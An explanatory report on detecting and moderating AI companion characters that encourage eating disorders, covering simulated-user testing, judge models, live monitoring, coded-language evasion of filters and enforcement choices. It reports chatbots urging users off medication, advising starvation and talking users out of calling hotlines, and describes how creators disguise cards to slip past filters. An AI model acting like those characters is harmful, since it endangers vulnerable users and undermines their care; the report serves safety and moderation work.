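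The most popular character, with 7.3 million interactions, described itself as compassionate and offered emotional support and coping strategies. When the tester first suggested stopping the medication, at message 48, the character asked about side effects and whether a doctor knew. About 16 messages later it praised the decision to stop as brave. By message 97 it had given the tester a plan for reducing the dose, and when the tester mentioned that their psychiatrist favoured the drug, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

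The psychiatrist character resisted for longer, taking 93 messages to go from warning against stopping to supporting the idea. Even if that count includes both sides, it is more than 45 turns, so the character would probably have passed a 15-turn test.

Safeguards clearly weakened in two of the five conversations, although all five characters ran on the same default model. Each character had only one conversation, so the test can't show whether the difference came from the cards or from chance. It also can't separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the tester repeatedly returning to the subject. The conversations were about medication, not eating disorders, but the supportive character in the labelling guide's hard case is also harmful because it talks a user out of treatment. And a reviewer looking for eating-disorder content would have found nothing worrying in the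 cards of the two characters that failed.

### A procedure for testing a character

A platform can combine the best parts of these designs. It needs several simulated users, because a character may respond differently to a teenager who dislikes her body than to an adult who is already ill. The table describes four invented examples.

| Simulated user | Age | Risk | How the subject comes up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
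| Priya | 15 | No disorder, but wants to be thinner | Repeats a classmate's remark about her body |
| Callum | 24 | Has anorexia and no treatment | Is proud of not eating and wants praise |
| Denise | 41 | In recovery, close to relapse | Is thinking of leaving her therapist |
| Sam | 30 | None | Never raises food or weight |

The test user Sam is meant to catch characters that bring up dieting unprompted. The platform should also vary the test users' body sizes, since Wang and colleagues found that chatbots were less careful with heavier people.

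Each test should be a new chat that uses the same model and filters real users get, with nothing in the model's input to indicate that it is a test. Most chats can last about 15 turns, but some should run past 100 messages and return to the subject several times. Using at least two models to play the users helps, since one may refuse to role-play or push too gently.

A judge model then applies the written rule to every reply, and the conversation fails if any reply breaks it. A character that agrees to a plan not to eat breaks the rule even if the user proposed the plan. The judge should quote the offending reply so that the verdict is easy to check, and record where in the conversation it appeared, which shows whether the tests are long enough.

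A second judge, using a different model and without access to the first verdict, should rescore every conversation that the first judge failed or marked as uncertain. If the two judges disagree, a person decides. Small error rates add up over many tests. If the first judge wrongly fails 2 percent of harmless conversations, a harmless character tested in 59 conversations has a 70 percent chance of at least one false failure. If the second judge repeats only one in 20 of those mistakes, the chance falls to about 6 percent.

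Finally, the platform should run the same tests on a plain character whose card contains little more than "a friendly companion". If that character fails as often as the suspected one, the problem is in the model, and deleting the suspected character would achieve very little. The Character.AI result for two neutral characters suggests that the plain character's failure rate could be high.

### Kentucky's allegations

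An unredacted version of Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI, filed in October 2026, alleges that in 2025 one of the company's chatbots insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and advised them to starve themselves to lose weight (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). The company did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and the circumstances of the chats are unclear. The user may have asked for a cruel coach, or an ordinary character may have become cruel without warning. A moderator would need to read the character's card and the whole conversation to know which happened.

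The Kentucky Attorney General also alleges that the company exposed children to an uncontrolled experiment without any safety measures. That is overstated, since Kieserman's team confirmed that Character.AI had at least a keyword check. The state makes narrower allegations that the platform lacked effective age verification, parental controls and adequate content filtering, and that children could get around its 2025 limits by entering a false birth date. These are easier to believe, though the state still has to prove them.

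In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, published the day after the Reuters report, Oberoi (2026) described trying and failing to reproduce the alleged behaviour. This is weak evidence that the problem has gone. The safeguards Character.AI had added since 2025 may have worked, but a few chats would probably have missed an occasional fault.

### How many conversations to run

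If a fault appears in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent test conversations all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, a tester needs enough conversations to bring that figure down to 0.05 or less. For a fault in 5 percent of conversations, that takes at least 59.

| Share of conversations with the fault | Chance that 10 tests find it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
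| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

The calculation holds only if the judge catches every fault. If it catches 90 percent of them, a fault that occurs in 5 percent of conversations is flagged in only 4.5 percent, and the tester needs 66 conversations.

Independence is harder to achieve. Running Sam's script 59 times would reveal almost nothing about how a character treats someone with anorexia. Suppose a character encourages starvation in 20 percent of its chats with Callum and never with the other three users. If the tester picks one of the four at random each time, the fault appears in 5 percent of tests and the tester needs 59 tests. Testing with Callum alone would take 14. The best way to save money is therefore to test first with the users who seem most at risk. The tester still needs to include the others, because the guess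 about who is most at risk may be wrong.

Testing every new character would be very expensive. A platform that gets 300,000 new characters a day and runs 59 chats of 15 turns with each would have to generate more than 265 million character replies daily, plus the simulated users' messages. Testing only the 570 cards that the better detector flagged in the earlier example and the 3,000 that contained too little to judge would take just over 3 million replies. Starting with 14 chats per character would reduce that to about 750,000, and the platform could run longer tests on any character that produced a borderline reply.

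A passing test result also goes out of date. The platform has to retest a character after someone edits its card, and a change of model could alter every character at once. It would make sense to retest the most popular characters before each model change, since they could cause the most harm.

### Monitoring live chats

Software can also score real conversations as they happen. This would catch problems that nobody thought to simulate, including those that appear after 150 messages, but it has different drawbacks.

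| | Tests before publication | Monitoring of live chats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Any character, but only the users and situations that testers invent | Real users and long chats, but little evidence on new or unpopular characters |
| Cost | Rises with the number of characters and tests | Rises with the number of messages |
| Delay | Holds up publication, but can find a fault before anyone meets it | Finds a fault only after a user has seen it |
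| Privacy | Involves no real person's chats | Exposes intimate conversations to software and sometimes to staff |

A platform needs to test new characters and also monitor those with many users, because a character that passes 59 tests can still have a fault that appears in 1 percent of chats. Over 10,000 chats, that fault would produce 100 harmful ones.

Detectors for live conversations are still fairly poor. Liao and colleagues trained one on their simulated chats. They cut each harmful conversation off after the first harmful reply and labelled it unsafe. If the character had replied before that, they also used the conversation up to its previous reply as a safe example. This taught the detector to look for the point where a chat turned harmful, and cut the false positive rate to 27 percent, from 46 percent when training on whole conversations.

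The false positive rate of 27 percent was measured on unusually hard safe examples, most of which came from conversations that were about to go wrong. The detector would be unusable if that rate applied to every chat, but it should do better on small talk.

The detector's F1 was 0.77 on simulated chats but only 0.42 and 0.59 on two collections of real companion conversations. A lower share of harmful chats can reduce F1 by itself, which may explain part of the drop to 0.42. It can't explain the drop to 0.59, because harmful chats were more common in that collection than in the simulated test. A company should test any detector trained on simulations on real conversations before relying on it.

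### Combining signals from many chats

One flagged chat is weak evidence about a character, because the detector may be wrong or the user may have steered the conversation. A pattern of flagged chats across many users is much better evidence.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 characters with 200 chats each, and 100 of those characters encourage disordered eating in 5 percent of their chats. The platform's detector catches 80 percent of harmful chats and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. On average, a harmless character would get two flags and a harmful one about ten.

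| Rule for sending a character to a reviewer | Harmful characters sent | Harmless characters sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 flagged chat | 100 of 100 | about 86,500 |
| At least 8 flagged chats | about 78 of 100 | about 100 |

If the platform waits for eight flags before reviewing a character, it misses 22 of the harmful characters but cuts the review queue from more than 86,000 characters to about 180. More than half of the characters in that queue would still be harmless, so the flag count should trigger a review and never a removal. The threshold also has to rise with the number of chats, because a harmless character with 2,000 chats would get 20 flags by chance.

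The calculation treats chats as independent, but one user may account for dozens of them. It's better to count how many users had a flagged chat. Eight flags from one person may mean that the person wants a starvation coach and keeps pushing characters into that role. If the flags come from eight different users, the character is the more likely cause.

A simple count of flagged replies would be unfair to recovery companions. Their users often talk about eating disorders, so the detector will probably make more mistakes on their chats than on chats with a pirate character. It would help to compare each character with others that discuss the same subject, and to have the second judge read flagged replies before they are counted.

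Other evidence can lower the threshold for a review. If the card was borderline or the character failed a simulated test, three or four flagged users might be enough. User reports are also valuable because they come from someone who saw the conversation. According to Horwitz, the unredacted complaint cites a March 2025 email to Character.AI's help centre about a chatbot that had become aggressive.

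A new or obscure character may never have 200 chats. The platform can pool the character's chats with those of near-identical cards, including copies the same creator published under other names. For a character with only a few chats, simulated tests work better.

### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

People tell these characters things they may not have told anyone else, and some believe that nobody is listening. Hengesbach and Winters reported on five therapist and psychiatrist characters, all of which claimed that the conversation was confidential, though Character.AI's policies allow it to share user data with third parties. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that state attorneys general quoted one of those promises in a bankruptcy filing.

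Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license substantially all its assets (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned that the company held private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

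Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the opening bidder offered $10 million for the consumer app and user data, including chat logs. The states say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors.

Safety monitoring did not cause this, since the company would have stored chats anyway so that users could continue them. But monitoring can also produce a more dangerous record, a list of people whose conversations suggest an eating disorder. A future owner of the company could use that list for advertising, or a thief could publish it.

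A platform can monitor chats without building that list. It can score each reply as the model generates it and keep only the score, the character's name and a scrambled user code that expires after a few weeks. These records are enough to count how many different people had a flagged chat. When a character reaches the threshold, staff can first run new simulated tests and read an excerpt from a real conversation only if the tests are inconclusive. The platform should delete the excerpt once the case and any appeal are over. It should also stop its characters from promising confidentiality.

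A company that deletes chats can't search them for coded terms its moderators learn later. For example, if users adopt a term in March and moderators learn it in June, the spring's conversations will already be gone.

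## Keeping detectors accurate when users change their language

A detector can get worse even if nobody changes it, because users replace familiar words with new ones. A classifier trained on last year's character cards then catches fewer harmful characters. A detector is robust if its recall holds when users change their wording but not their meaning.

Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of harmful cards written in plain words and 55 percent of those that use coded terms. If 10 percent of harmful cards are coded, its overall recall is (0.9 × 90) + (0.1 × 55), or 86.5 percent. If the coded share rises to 60 percent, recall drops to (0.4 × 90) + (0.6 × 55), or 69 percent, even though the model hasn't changed.

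| Coded share of harmful cards | Overall recall | Missed per 1,000 harmful cards | Coded share of the cards caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 86.5% | 135 | 6% |
| 30% | 79.5% | 205 | 21% |
| 60% | 69% | 310 | 48% |

The number of missed cards more than doubles, and the company might not notice. Its removals would fall by a fifth, which could look like an improvement, and recall measured on its old test cards would still be 86.5 percent.

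Counting the coded cards among those caught would also mislead the company, because the classifier misses coded cards more often than plain ones. The company can correct for this by dividing the number caught in each group by the classifier's recall for that group. In the last row, the classifier catches 360 plain cards and 330 coded ones. Dividing 360 by 0.9 gives 400, and dividing 330 by 0.55 gives 600, which are the true numbers. The correction fails if the 55 percent recall for coded cards is out of date. It also leaves out cards that use a term so new that the classifier catches none of them.

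At that point, catching every remaining plain card would add only 4 points to overall recall, while raising recall on coded cards from 55 to 75 percent would add 12.

### How to measure robustness

The simplest test uses matched cards. A tester takes a set of harmful cards, writes a disguised version of each with the same meaning, and runs the detector on both sets. Because the sets differ only in wording, any gap in recall is due to the wording. Comparing plain cards from one source with coded cards from another is less informative, because one set may be milder.

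Harmless cards need disguised copies too. The dataset in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) includes a plain and a disguised version of each toxic and neutral sentence. The invented results below show what a tester would miss by using only harmful cards.

| | Flagged in plain form | Flagged in disguised form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 harmful cards | 180 | 170 |
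| 200 harmless cards | 4 | 90 |

The detector has learned to treat a disguise as proof of harm, so it would block nearly half of the recovery companions whose creators respelled "anorexia" to get past a word filter. Measuring recall alone would miss this problem, because recall falls only from 90 to 85 percent. A milder version of the problem occurs in real models. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested 12 models on Chinese text with altered characters. Accuracy was 6.1 points lower on the disguised items than on the same items in plain form, and both misses and false alarms increased. The drop stayed between 5.6 and 6.9 points when any one model was left out, so a single weak model wasn't responsible.

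Testers should also score detectors separately on respellings, coded terms and cards with no telltale words, because an average can hide a serious weakness in one category. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) tested nine models on toxic text disguised in eight ways. The table shows the share that two OpenAI models caught.

| Form of the text | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
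| Plain | 92% | 81% |
| Traditional characters | 92% | 94% |
| Emoji | 71% | 73% |
| Look-alike characters | 68% | 67% |
| Same-sounding characters | 49% | 49% |
| Average of all eight disguises | 70% | 73% |

If everyone on a platform used same-sounding characters, o3-mini's recall there would be 49 percent, not its average of 70 percent. The average also depends on what counts as a disguise. Traditional characters are everyday writing in Taiwan, and leaving them out would lower o3-mini's average to 67 percent.

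Separate scores require enough examples of each kind. With 20 coded cards, a measured recall of 55 percent could easily be wrong by 20 points, while 200 cards reduce the margin to about 7 points.

Finally, the test cards should be newer than the training cards. If a company splits its old cards at random, the same coded terms end up in both sets, and the score mostly measures how well the classifier has memorized them. It would be fairer to train on cards written up to June, for example, and test on cards from July to September. With a general language model, the company may not know exactly when the training data ends, so it should test on cards written after the model's release.

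*HALTT* (2026), a paper on how hateful vocabulary changes, summarises earlier studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on text written long before or after their training data. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on text from 2017 to 2022. Over those years, most got worse at recognising hateful text and better at recognising harmless text. Both would happen if the models flagged less text as familiar insults went out of use. The researchers blame a reliance on old word associations, and give the example of "gammon", a kind of ham that became a British insult. If a company tracked only overall accuracy, the gains on harmless text could hide the losses on hateful text.

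### Respellings and code words

In 2017 and 2018, misspelling an insult or leaving out a space could get a comment past a toxicity classifier. Language models handle respellings much better, at least in English, but code words are still a problem.

In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation that GPT-4o could recognise. A researcher then disguised each sentence in seven ways, each at five strengths, replacing roughly one additional important word at each step. Seven language models judged whether each of the 700 resulting sentences contained misinformation.

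GPT-4o mini still flagged more than 80 percent of the sentences at the highest of five strengths when the researcher respelled words as non-words, for example by replacing letters with digits. But when the researcher substituted unrelated words, 80 percent of the sentences escaped detection at the fourth strength. Substituting two or three words was enough to get half the sentences past each of the other six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, two of the newest models tested, were among the easiest to get past.

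That last result may be less serious than it sounds. The researcher made up the substitutions, so no community used them, and in a second test GPT-4o mini could recover the original from a single code word only 40 percent of the time. A sentence that has lost its meaning no longer contains misinformation, so a model should let it through. The study didn't test human readers, so we don't know whether they would have understood the sentences. Somebody who knows the community should therefore check that each disguised test card still means the same as the plain one. Still, a term that a community coined last month would be about as hard for a model to interpret as the ones in this experiment.

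Fillies and colleagues also point out that disguising a message more heavily makes it harder to detect, but fewer readers understand it. Members of a close community can understand more heavily disguised messages than strangers can because they share more background.

A coded name can attract users to a character, but the character won't coach them if its definition is too obscure for the model playing it to follow. Harmful instructions on a character's card therefore usually have to stay readable to a language model, and a platform can screen cards with a model at least as good as the one that plays them. This makes cards easier to moderate than hashtags, except when the card contains only a coded name and the user supplies the rest in conversation.

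*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) presents a dataset of real coded language from Chinese Google Maps reviews. Some customers hide a complaint inside a review that looks positive, often by using characters that sound like the words they mean. The researchers labelled 7,744 reviews by hand, 900 of which contained coded language, and asked five models to find it.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
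| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 80% |

The better models did fairly well, considering they had only a definition and a few examples. But the researchers had deliberately gathered coded reviews. When they read all 5,391 Chinese reviews in a restaurant review collection, only 19, or 0.35 percent, were coded. Gemini's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 6 percent of ordinary reviews. If it did the same in that collection, about 19 of every 20 flags would be wrong.

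Detecting coded language is also different from detecting harm. A complaint about noodles is harmless even in code, and a platform that flagged every card with a hidden meaning would mostly flag jokes and references that only fans understand.

### Slang and implied meaning

Informal language is hard to judge even when nobody is hiding anything. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,000 conversations of 50 messages each from Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, and tested four language models on them. The best, gpt-oss-120b, had a recall of 71 percent and a precision of 31 percent, so it missed more than a quarter of the harmful material and most of its flags were wrong. Children often misspell words and use slang that adults don't know, so a detector that treats odd spelling as evasion would suspect most of them.

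In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on private Instagram messages donated by 151 people aged 13 to 21. The model identified whether a message concerned self-harm or suicide with 99 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 89 percent when it also had to judge whether the writer was talking about their own risk, talking about somebody else's, or joking or exaggerating. Giving the model 15 to 20 messages at a time raised that to 91 percent.

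The scores may be somewhat too high. The team doubled the dataset with automatically reworded copies, apparently before splitting it into training and test sets, so the model may have been tested on copies of conversations it had trained on. The gap between scores on the two tasks is still believable, and it matches the difficulty with character cards, where detecting that Tomas, the frightened patient from the labelling guide, has anorexia is easy but deciding whether Odile's card approves of her anorexia takes judgment.

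Emoji also carry implied meaning. For *Just a Scratch* (2025), Ghosh, Singh and colleagues collected 4,206 posts, mostly from mental health and self-harm forums on Reddit, and added 1,000 that ChatGPT wrote and people edited. They also built a table of 100 emoji that a model can use alongside the post. It gives each emoji's ordinary meaning, its meaning in talk about self-harm and how likely it is to signal serious intent.

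The table is a useful idea, but training on the posts is risky. One emoji appeared 1,337 times in self-harm posts and 56 times in the others, while another appeared 3 times in self-harm posts and 721 times in the others. A model could score well by memorising which emoji belong to which group, then fail when users switched to different ones. Splitting the training and test posts by date would expose this weakness, which a random split would hide.

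### Defences and their costs

Normalisation, which turns look-alike symbols back into letters, is the cheapest defence. Kaushik and Hasan recommend combining rules like this with approximate matching and an up-to-date slang list because these may catch respellings better and faster than a language model, though they didn't test this. Results from Fillies and colleagues suggest that for a platform already using a good language model, the main benefit would be lower cost. Normalisation makes "4n4" indistinguishable from the name Ana, and it doesn't catch code words.

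A company can also train its classifier on disguised copies of cards that reviewers have already labelled. Software makes the copies, and each one keeps the original's label. The company has to disguise harmless cards too, or the classifier will treat any disguise as harmful, like the detector in the invented table above. Retraining takes time, and somebody has to check that recall on plain cards hasn't fallen. The classifier also learns only the kinds of disguise that the company thought of.

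A company can respond faster with a language model that reads the written rule. Moderators can add a newly discovered term to a glossary in the prompt and apply it to every new card the same afternoon. Each entry should give the innocent meaning as well as the coded one. For "Ed Sheeran", moderators might write that the name usually refers to the singer, that some communities use it for eating disorders, and that the name alone is never enough to flag a card. Without that last part, the glossary would work like a blocklist. A long glossary makes every check more expensive, and moderators have to remove terms that have gone out of use.

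Creators can respell a word more easily than they can change their history on the platform. The platform may know that it has removed two of a creator's earlier characters, that the new character card nearly copies one of them, or that links to it come from accounts known for sharing starvation coaches. Kaushik and Hasan found that a small number of users accounted for most of the blocked messages, and they recommend slower, more careful checks for users the filter has blocked repeatedly. Their count can't include users who always got past the filter.

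Account history helps by identifying groups of creators whose cards are more likely to be harmful. In the earlier screening example, where one card in 1,000 was harmful, only 8 percent of flags were correct at the 1 percent false positive rate. If one new card in 20 were harmful among creators with an earlier removal, about 83 percent of the same detector's flags for that group would be correct.

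Account signals can cast suspicion on people who resemble the group without belonging to it. Someone in recovery may still follow old friends from a pro-eating-disorder community, and someone whose recovery character was removed by mistake would face extra suspicion the next time. A determined creator can also open a new account, which has no history. Platforms should therefore use account signals to decide which cards to test or read first, and judge each card by its content. Using network links also requires records of who associates with whom around an illness, so platforms should keep those records briefly and only for this purpose.

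### Finding new terms

The usual way to find new terms for a glossary is to start with a few confirmed ones, called seeds, and collect everything that contains them. Software then ranks the other words in that material, and specialists remove the unrelated ones. In Chancellor's 2016 Instagram study, nine seed tags led to 222 candidates, and the researchers kept 72.

It's better to rank words by how often they appear beside the seeds relative to how often they appear overall, because a simple count favors words that are common everywhere. In this invented example, a platform has 200,000 cards, 500 of which contain a seed, and "lantern" is a coded term.

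| Word | Cards with a seed | All cards | Ratio of the two shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| love | 250 (50%) | 90,000 (45%) | 1.1 |
| recovery | 100 (20%) | 1,000 (0.5%) | 40 |
| lantern | 15 (3%) | 40 (0.02%) | 150 |

"Love" is the most frequent word but doesn't help moderators identify harmful cards. "Lantern" has the highest ratio, but "recovery" also scores highly, so a specialist has to read the list. The software should ignore very rare words, because a word that appears on only one card, which happens to contain a seed, would get a ratio of 400. Once a specialist confirms "lantern", moderators can read the other 25 cards that contain it. Some may be starvation coaches that no seed would have found, and others may use the word literally.

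Confirmed terms then become new seeds. Wan and colleagues began with 23 coded reviews that people had shared online or journalists had reported. They compiled a list of 100 coded expressions from these and others they found in restaurant reviews. They searched for those expressions, checked the results by hand and added new ones, repeating the process until they found nothing new. An existing dictionary of same-sounding words helped them reach a total of 184 expressions. A search like this can stop too early because it can't reach a group of terms that never appears with anything already on the list.

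The software's suggestions can also be overwhelming. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested ways of finding political dog whistles, phrases that sound innocent to most people but carry a hostile message for insiders. They gave each system a fifth of the known terms as seeds and checked how many of the rest it found in 7 million tweets.

One system retrieved tweets similar to those containing seed terms and had a small language model list the coded terms in them. It found 60 percent of the hidden terms, but under 1 percent of its suggestions were correct. That works out to roughly 8,700 suggestions for about 80 real terms. At ten seconds each, a specialist would need about 24 hours to read them. The most precise system made about 20 suggestions, and only two were correct.

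Newer models would probably do better. The precision figures may also be too low, because the test counted real coded terms as mistakes if they weren't on the researchers' list. But the systems had particular trouble with emoji, phrases that also have common innocent uses, and recent terms, which are the ones a moderator most needs to find.

Character cards create a further problem. Many contain only a name and a greeting, and a creator who uses a coded term to avoid "anorexia" has no reason to put both on the same card. Platforms can look for connections elsewhere:

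- other cards by the same creator
- what people search for just after the platform blocks a search
- the names and taglines of characters that encouraged starvation in test conversations

The last source seems especially promising, because the test identifies the harm from the replies and needs no seed word at all.

Deciding what a candidate means takes both familiarity with the community and clinical expertise. Shaveet and colleagues propose a continuously updated collection of pro-eating-disorder videos. People who know the community's current references would help find and interpret the videos, and clinicians would then judge them. For instance, K-pop images were less often linked with this material before the early 2020s, so an older dataset would contain few of them. The researchers' existing TikTok dataset covers only one year, and they note that academic studies can take more than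 one or two years to appear.

One proposal is to recruit people in recovery who already come across this content in their feeds. They would know the references, but a company should be careful about asking them to look for more. It could pay them to report what they happen to see, let them stop when they want, and have other staff do the searching.

The resulting list of terms should stay private, since publishing it would show people what to search for. Fillies and colleagues similarly share their disguised sentences only with approved researchers.

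### What a rejection teaches a creator

Every rejection gives the card's creator some information about the filter. If the message says "the word 'anorexia' is not allowed", the creator knows exactly what to change. Even without a reason, the creator knows that something on the card triggered the filter, and a patient creator can find out what by trial and error.

The Roblox study shows how persistent users respond to this kind of feedback. Roblox replaces blocked text with hash signs that players can see. The researchers recorded about 2 million messages from four games in 2024 and 2025, and found hash signs in about 88,000. They read 12,612 messages from 94 users who each had at least seven masked messages. These users split messages across several lines, reworded them, changed spellings and switched to code words. Some tried one version after another to learn what the filter would allow.

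The researchers chose these 94 people because the filter had repeatedly masked their messages, so the study can't show how many users gave up after their first masked message. It also had no comparison group of users who received less feedback, some of whom would probably have kept trying anyway. Still, the study is good evidence that visible word-by-word blocking lets determined users learn where the limits are.

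Retrying takes longer with a character card than with a chat message, but the reward is greater because one card that gets through can reach thousands of people. Creators can also learn from each other. Graphika found makers of harmful characters exchanging advice on social media and through links to text-sharing sites.

The main argument for giving reasons is that platforms sometimes reject harmless cards by mistake. If a platform rejects someone's recovery companion without explanation, they may conclude that the whole subject is forbidden and give up, or they may respell "anorexia", which makes a harmless card look more suspicious. They also can't write a useful appeal without knowing what the platform objected to. This hurts the platform too, because appeals from honest creators are one of the few ways it can learn about its false alarms.

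A sensible compromise is to explain the rule without naming the word or score that triggered the decision. The message could read, "This character appears to praise the user for not eating." The creator can then remove the praise, as the platform wants, or report that the classifier misread the card. A determined creator may disguise the praise instead, but they would learn little from the message about which wording to avoid. This only works if the detector judges meaning. A platform that uses a plain blocklist can't honestly give this kind of explanation, because it knows only that a word matched.

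The platform should save each rejected draft and compare it with the creator's next submission. If the new version has the same meaning in different words, the two drafts form a matched pair written by a real user, which is better test material than a disguise invented by staff. Any unfamiliar word in the new version is a candidate for the glossary. A person should read the card after two or three near-identical attempts, partly because honest creators also reword drafts when they don't understand a refusal.

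Nobody seems to have measured which kind of rejection message works best on character platforms. A company could test this by randomly sending some creators of rejected cards a general notice and others an explanation of the rule, then counting how many in each group fix the card, disguise it, appeal or leave.

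## Choosing what to do with a flagged character

Once a reviewer has flagged a character, the platform can delete it, hide it, restrict who can use it, change how the model plays it, or add a warning. It can also act against the creator's account.

| Action | Whom it protects | What it costs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the character | Everyone who might have found it, including people with a link | The creator loses the work, and current users lose a companion overnight | The creator publishes a copy under another name |
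| Make it private | Everyone except the creator | The creator loses the audience | The creator, who may be ill, can still talk to it |
| Drop it from search and recommendations | Mostly newcomers | Honest creators lose users and may not know why | People still reach it through links and outside catalogues |
| Restrict it to adults | Minors whose age the platform knows | Some adults have to prove their age | Minors lie about their age, and adults who are ill get no protection |
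| Change the model's instructions | Everyone who chats with it | Staff have to retest it, and dark fiction may turn bland | The new instruction loses its hold in a long chat |
| Show a warning first | People who would rather avoid the subject | Very little | Most people click through |
| Link to help | People who are ready to accept help | Very little | Users ignore the link, or the character talks them out of using it |
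| Penalise the account | Users of the creator's future characters | A creator punished by mistake may lose everything they have made | The creator opens a new account |

Making a character private is probably a mild compromise when the character is a crude joke, but it works badly for a starvation coach. The creator keeps access, and some people write these coaches for their own use, so the creator may be the person most at risk.

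Changing the model's instructions is the only action that can repair a character. Suppose a boyfriend character with a harmless card goes along with users who say they won't eat. The company can add a hidden line telling the model never to praise restriction, whatever the character's personality. If a plain test character fails just as often, the line belongs in every character's instructions. Staff then need to repeat the tests, including the longest ones.

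A platform could also freeze a character, so that users can read their old conversations but get no new replies. Character.AI did something similar for whole accounts when it stopped minors from chatting but still let them review their earlier chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Freezing would suit a disputed recovery companion, whose users might otherwise lose something like a diary, but not a starvation coach, whose old replies are themselves harmful.

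Account penalties need more care than they usually get, because a fixed strike limit is hardest on the honest creators who make the most characters. Suppose a platform bans anyone after three removals, and its reviewers wrongly remove 5 percent of recovery characters. An innocent creator with five such characters has about a 0.1 percent chance of a ban, but with 20 characters the chance rises to about 7.5 percent. It would be fairer to look at the share of a creator's characters that broke the rule, and to count only removals that a second reviewer has confirmed.

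### Whether warnings work

Generic warnings do little to protect people from distress. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined 12 studies. People who saw a warning felt worse while waiting for the material than people who didn't, and the warning didn't reduce their distress once they had seen it. Warnings also didn't reliably lead people to avoid the material.

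Instagram's blurred screens over sensitive pictures have a similar problem. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (2022), Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi found that roughly 80 to 85 percent of participants wanted to uncover a blurred picture or did so when given the choice. People with more severe psychological symptoms were no more likely to leave it covered.

*Don't Get the Message* (Martijn, Smeets and colleagues, 2009), an older field study, is more encouraging. It examined a warning text that visitors had to click past before entering Dutch pro-anorexia websites, and about a third turned back. We can't tell from the count whether they went to another site instead, and they were probably the least committed visitors. But a click-through warning takes a platform little effort to add, and stopping a third of casual visitors would be worthwhile.

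The studies disagree largely because they measured different things. A warning can deter curious users without making the material less upsetting for those who continue. On a character platform, a warning might therefore help with a grim story such as that of Tomas, the frightened patient from the labelling guide. It won't solve the problem of a coach whose users came for the cruelty, and it may even attract them.

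### Help that a character can argue against

Character.AI has added links to support services in stages. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes a pop-up linking to a suicide-prevention line whenever a chat touches on self-harm or suicide. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company outlined further measures in 2026, including mental health resources for users who express such thoughts, and closer oversight of conversations. The company doesn't seem to have published how many people follow the links or what happens to them afterwards.

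A suicide line is also a poor match for many people with eating disorders. Someone who is proud of not having eaten doesn't feel they are in crisis, and can easily dismiss a pop-up meant for suicidal people. A link to an eating-disorder service would be more relevant, though no trial seems to have compared the two on a chatbot.

The model can't be trusted to offer help by itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites an October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, in which ChatGPT for Teens failed to reliably recommend a hotline or a professional in conversations about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and its maker has far more money than most role-play sites.

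A character may also argue against using the helpline link. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls characters that advertised skill in "suicide prevention" in their profiles but drew users into scenes that romanticised suicide. One took offence when the reporters said they wanted help from humans, and discouraged them from contacting a hotline. Unlike a helpline number on an ordinary web page, a link in a chat can appear beside a character giving reasons not to call. Software outside the character's control should therefore display the link, and the chat should stop if the character argues against it.

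### Deleting content or leaving the words searchable

Some researchers prefer to keep eating-disorder terms searchable and attach help to the results, as Instagram did with its advisories. Someone who searches for "anorexia" has told the platform what they are looking for, and blocking the search wastes a chance to show them something useful. Blocking also hides recovery material and encourages users to respell the terms.

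The argument for deletion is that putting a link beside harmful material leaves the material there. A person looking for a starvation coach can scroll past the link, and the harm continues as long as the conversation does. The studies of warnings give little reason to think a notice would prevent that harm.

A character platform has more options than Instagram had with hashtags. Instagram had to treat each tag as a single unit, even when recovery posts and starvation tips shared it. A character platform can delete the pro-anorexia coaches and leave the word searchable. A search for "anorexia" would then show a link to help, followed by characters that reviewers have checked. This seems clearly better than returning nothing, provided that the checks include test conversations. Without them, the platform would be recommending untested companions to people who are ill, and the virtual boyfriend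 who warned users against doctors would probably rank high in the results.

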